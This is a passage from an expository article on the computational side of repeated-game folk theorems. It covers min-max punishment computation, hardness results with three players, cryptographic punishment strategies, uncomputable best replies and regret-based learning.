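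Testing separate blocks solves this problem, but each block adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose two players toss coins in blocks of 2000 rounds and punish if either's share of heads is off by at least five percentage points. The formula of Capitaine and colleagues limits the risk of a false alarm to about 0.0004 per block, but over infinitely many blocks one is certain eventually. Neither test can deter a deviation that is undetectable in Lehrer's sense, because such a deviation does not change what the other players see.

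### The missing general formula

In 2011, Renault and Tomala wrote that finding a general formula for the uniform equilibrium payoffs was an open and difficult problem, even for two players. Semi-standard information was the only non-trivial case solved for any number of players and any payoffs. Two-player games in which one player sees nothing were still unsolved in general, although the prisoner's dilemma is easy to solve in that case. It was also unknown whether discounted equilibrium payoffs always lie in the uniform set, and whether all Banach limits yield that set.

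Later work has made progress on parts of the problem. Valizadeh and Gohari's theorem concerns the punishment level, and Benso's concerns discounted games with messages. Capitaine and colleagues cite a 2022 folk theorem by Sugaya for players with private signals, who coordinate punishments through their actions after long review phases. Such folk theorems give conditions under which all the usual payoffs are still equilibrium payoffs. A general formula would also have to determine the equilibrium payoffs when those conditions fail.

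## Computing the punishment levels and the strategies

The folk theorem guarantees that equilibrium strategies exist, but players must find them before they can use them. They need a main path that gives every player i at least the punishment level v_i and, for each i, mixed actions with which the other players hold i to v_i. A computer can find both quickly for two players, but the punishments become difficult to compute with three or more.

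### Two players

Suppose player 2 wants to punish player 1 and plays each action b with probability y_b. She has to choose these probabilities so that a number v is as small as possible, subject to

Σ y_b g_1(a, b) ≤ v for every action a of player 1,

where the y_b are nonnegative and sum to 1. The constraints mean that none of player 1's actions gives him more than v, so the smallest possible v is v_1. Since the unknowns enter only linearly, this is a linear program. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

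Take the following game.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |

If player 2 plays left with probability q, the constraints are 3q ≤ v for top and 2 − q ≤ v for bottom. Since 3q increases with q and 2 − q decreases, v is smallest where they are equal, at q = 1/2, so v_1 = 3/2. Similarly, player 1 holds player 2 to v_2 = 3/2 by playing top with probability 1/2.

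Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, used the folk theorem to find equilibria of two-player games with long-run average payoffs. Munoz de Cote and Littman, in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended the method, which works as follows:

1. Solve the two linear programs to find v_1, v_2 and the punishments.
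2. Look for a feasible point that gives both players more than these levels. Munoz de Cote and Littman choose the egalitarian point, which makes the smaller of the two players' gains over v_i as large as possible.
3. Reach this point by alternating between outcomes, and deter deviations with the punishments.
4. If no point gives both players more, as in matching pennies, let each play the mixed action that guarantees him v_i.

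In the example, the egalitarian point is (1.8, 1.8). The players reach it by repeating a cycle of three rounds of bottom and left, each paying (1, 3), and two rounds of top and left, each paying (3, 0). With two players, this point is always either an outcome or on the line segment between two outcomes, so a computer can check all pairs. If each player has ten actions, there are 4950 pairs of outcomes.

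The strategies are also short. Burkov and Chaib-draa's survey *Repeated games for MAS* describes them as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. There is one state for each round of the cycle and, for each player, a chain of punishment states that leads back to the start of the cycle. Thirteen rounds of punishment are enough here. The most tempting deviation is for player 2 to collect 3 in each of the first three rounds and then play right in the fourth, which gives her 2 instead of 0. If she does this every time, she averages (11 + 13 · 1.5)/17, or about 1.79, which is less than 1.8. The automaton needs 5 + 2 · 13 = 31 states. Because the punishments end, the equilibrium is subgame-perfect under the average criterion.

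Players who would accept any equilibrium can skip the search. The lecture slides *Repeated Games* suggest using the payoffs that result when both players use the mixed actions that guarantee them v_i. In the example, these payoffs are only (1.5, 1.5).

### Why one round is harder than infinitely many

In the repeated game, one can compute each punishment separately, because a punisher doesn't have to play a best reply in the current round. An equilibrium of the one-shot game requires each player's mixed action to be a best reply to the other's, so one has to find both actions at once.

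Computer scientists proved in 2006 that finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete, even with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A typical problem uses an enormous network of one-way links, in which every node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node with a link out but none in, the task is to find another node where a path begins or ends. Such a node must exist because the path from the given node has to end somewhere, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

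A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists. Approximation doesn't help if the tolerance has to shrink like a power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. The folk theorem seemed to offer a way around this hard problem, and it does for two players.

### Three players and a colouring problem

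With three players, the constraint on v contains products y_b z_c of the two punishers' probabilities, so the program is no longer linear. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) proved in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that even approximating the min-max level is then NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems that includes many puzzles and scheduling tasks.

Their proof uses one of these problems, deciding whether one can colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that linked nodes always differ. Players 1 and 2 each name a node and a colour. Player 3 picks one of these two players and guesses which node that player named. He gets 1 if he is right, or if the other two give one node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour, and 0 otherwise.

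If the network has n nodes and a valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can agree on it and each name a random node. They never contradict each other, and player 3 gets 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, players 1 and 2 can either name some node more often than the rest, which makes guessing easier for player 3, or name all nodes about equally often and sometimes contradict each other. Borgs and colleagues show that player 3 then gets at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). In a network of four nodes that are all linked to each other, three colours are not enough, so player 3 gets at least 13/48 instead of 1/4. Anyone who could compute min-max levels precisely could therefore solve the colouring problem.

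The difficulty depends on the punishers randomizing independently. If players 1 and 2 shared a secret random source, they could always name the same random node in the same colour, so player 3's correlated min-max level is 1/n for every network.

### The kibitzer

Even if punishments are hard to compute, equilibria might be easy to find, since players might manage with milder threats. Borgs and colleagues rule this out for the general case by adding a player, the kibitzer, to a one-shot game. The kibitzer names one of the original players and an action that player could have taken instead. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever the switch would have gained, or receives from him whatever it would have lost. Everyone else gets 0. If the original game is the prisoner's dilemma and both players cooperate, the kibitzer can name player 1 and defection, and collect 4 − 3 = 1.

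Each original player can avoid an expected loss by best-replying to the others. The kibitzer can also secure 0, by naming player 1 and choosing the action at random with the same probabilities as player 1. Since the payoffs always sum to zero, everyone gets exactly 0 in every equilibrium of the repeated game. If the original players' mixed actions in some round were not an equilibrium of the original game, one of them would have a profitable switch. The kibitzer could name it, gain in that round and secure 0 in all later ones, so he would end up with more than 0. The players must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round, however patient they are.

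An algorithm that finds equilibria of three-player repeated games would thus also find equilibria of two-player one-shot games. Knowing the min-max levels is not enough to find an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the kibitzer game these levels are all 0, but the actions that hold the kibitzer to 0 are exactly the equilibria of the two-player game, which are hard to find.

The result extends to approximate equilibria under discounting. For three players, finding one is PPAD-complete under randomised reductions when the tolerance is 1/n^c for any constant c and 1 − δ is at least some fixed power of 1/n. This limit on patience matters because the strategies in the theorem may compute for longer as the game goes on, so players with long-run average payoffs could spend an exponentially long opening phase finding the punishments by brute force. A uniform equilibrium allows this because no finite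 number of rounds affects the long-run average, but its horizon T_0 would be extremely large.

Whether players move simultaneously also matters. When they take turns, *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (Roth, Balcan and colleagues, 2009) gives an efficient way to compute approximate equilibria for any number of players.

### Easy cases

Hardness results concern the worst games, and many others are easier. *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games* (Andersen and Conitzer, 2013) uses randomly chosen punishments instead of searching for the harshest one. Each punisher picks k actions at random and mixes evenly among them. The algorithm then calculates how much a deviator could still get and looks for an outcome that gives every player at least that much.

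Suppose three players have 100 actions each and all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1. With k = 30, each of a deviator's actions gives him the average of 900 random payoffs. Andersen and Conitzer's bound puts the probability that any player could get more than 0.6 while being punished below one in 100,000. About one outcome in 16 gives all three players more than 0.6, so a search finds one quickly. The method usually fails in zero-sum games, where a player has nothing to gain from cooperating and even a slightly weak punishment leaves him a reason to deviate.

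Borgs and colleagues found that computing min-max levels remains hard even in games with special structure, such as symmetric three-player games and games where many players choose routes through a congested network. One can approximate the levels if there are few actions and only the number of players choosing each one matters. But one-shot equilibria are also easy to approximate in those games, so the folk theorem offers no computational advantage.

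### Punishers who use encryption

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof by Borgs and colleagues but challenge the conclusion. If players care about efficient computation because their own computing power is limited, the same limit should apply to deviators. Their model makes these assumptions:

- **Bounded players:** everyone, including a deviator, uses a randomised program that runs in polynomial time.
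- **Private memory:** the programs can remember secrets from earlier rounds.
- **Encryption:** secure public-key encryption exists. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key can read it.
- **Patience:** the number of players and the range of payoffs are fixed, and 1 − δ is at most a certain power of 1/n.

The players follow a cycle until someone deviates. The others then exchange a secret through actions the deviator can see, with some actions standing for 0 and the rest for 1. Each punisher publishes a key this way, and one of them chooses a random seed and sends it to the others encrypted. They all compute the same sequence of numbers from the seed, which looks random to anyone without the seed. They use this sequence to correlate their actions and hold the deviator to w_i.

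This solves the computational problem because one can compute the correlated punishments by linear programming. In the kibitzer game, the players can secretly follow a correlated equilibrium of the original game, in which a hidden lottery determines the action recommended to each player and no player gains by switching to another. Following such an equilibrium also holds the kibitzer to at most 0, and one can compute it by linear programming.

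The result is a computational ε-equilibrium, which an algorithm can find in polynomial time. In all sufficiently large games, no player can gain more than ε by switching to another polynomial-time strategy, and ε can shrink like any chosen power of 1/n. It is not an ε-equilibrium in the ordinary sense, because a deviator with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the published keys and encrypted messages and predict every later action. Punishers normally cannot keep a secret from their target under perfect monitoring, but here they can because the target does not have enough time to compute the seed.

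The exchange also takes time. If each action conveys one bit, a 2000-bit key takes 2000 rounds to publish, and the deviator goes unpunished meanwhile. Such a threat would deter only very patient players.

Halpern and colleagues also obtain a computational version of subgame perfection, in which the punishment ends after a fixed number of rounds. Once a player has published a key, some program contains the matching private key, even if nobody could find that program efficiently. The players therefore generate new keys for every punishment, so that a player using such a program cannot gain much. Gossner had earlier used cryptography to sustain payoffs down to w_i in three-player games without discounting, but did not study how hard it is to find the strategies.

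### Best replies that no computer can find

A player may also have to compute a best reply to a known strategy. Burkov and Chaib-draa report that Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 how to do this in polynomial time when the strategy is a finite automaton. They also report that Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1990 that no efficient method exists in general if the opponent draws the automaton at random from several.

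A best reply to a more complicated strategy may exist but not be computable, so no program can produce it even with unlimited time and memory. Vicki Knoblauch proved this for the prisoner's dilemma with long-run average payoffs. The following version shows why.

Suppose player 2 cooperates and expects player 1 to do the same, except in rounds whose number is a perfect square. In round n², player 1 must say whether program n, run on input n, stops with output 0, by cooperating for yes or defecting for no. Player 2 runs all these programs a little further every round. If a program stops and player 1's answer was wrong, or if player 1 defects in a non-square round, player 2 defects forever. She accepts either answer for programs that never stop. Her strategy is computable, and a player who always answers correctly gets an average payoff of 3.

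No computable strategy can do this. If a program produced player 1's answers, another program could, on input n, output 1 if his answer to question n is yes and 0 if it is no. This second program has some number m. On input m, it stops with an output that makes his answer to question m wrong. Player 2 eventually discovers the error, and player 1's average falls to at most 1.

Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, study games in which players use pure strategies. They show that the opponent has a computable strategy to which the player has a best reply, but no computable best reply, if and only if some outcome gives the player more than his min-max level over pure actions. Almost every interesting game meets this condition. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because a player who can predict the opponent's next action already wins every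 round. Dargaj and Simonsen also characterise the games in which such strategies can be part of a Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium. Their conditions can be checked efficiently.

Some equilibria of the repeated game therefore require a player to do something no computer can do. This does not affect the folk theorem, which needs only simple cycles and punishments.

### Learning to cooperate

Players could try to learn an equilibrium instead of computing it in advance. Many learning methods minimise external regret, which is how much more the best fixed action would have earned a player against the same opposing actions. Borgs and colleagues point out that, if PPAD problems are hard, no efficient general learning method can always be a best reply to itself in games with three or more players.

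Even with two players, such methods can miss the benefits of repetition. Whenever a player cooperates in the dilemma, defecting would have earned him one unit more against the same opposing action. His average regret can therefore approach zero only if the share of rounds in which he cooperates does too. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the player's result with what another strategy would have earned given how the opponents would have reacted to it. By this measure, two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's previous action have little regret.

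Low regret of this kind is not always possible. One opponent might punish a player forever for defecting in the first round, while another might punish him forever for cooperating, and the player cannot know in advance which he is facing. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how strongly strategies may depend on the distant past. Under further conditions, players who minimise the new regret, or a simplified version of it, can learn certain subgame-perfect equilibria. In experiments, they also reached more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest payoff if both players cooperate but is risky because the other player may not. However, minimising the new regret is a difficult optimisation problem. One of the three proposed algorithms assumes a subroutine that solves it, another uses the simplified regret, and the third requires opponents who change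 their strategies slowly.
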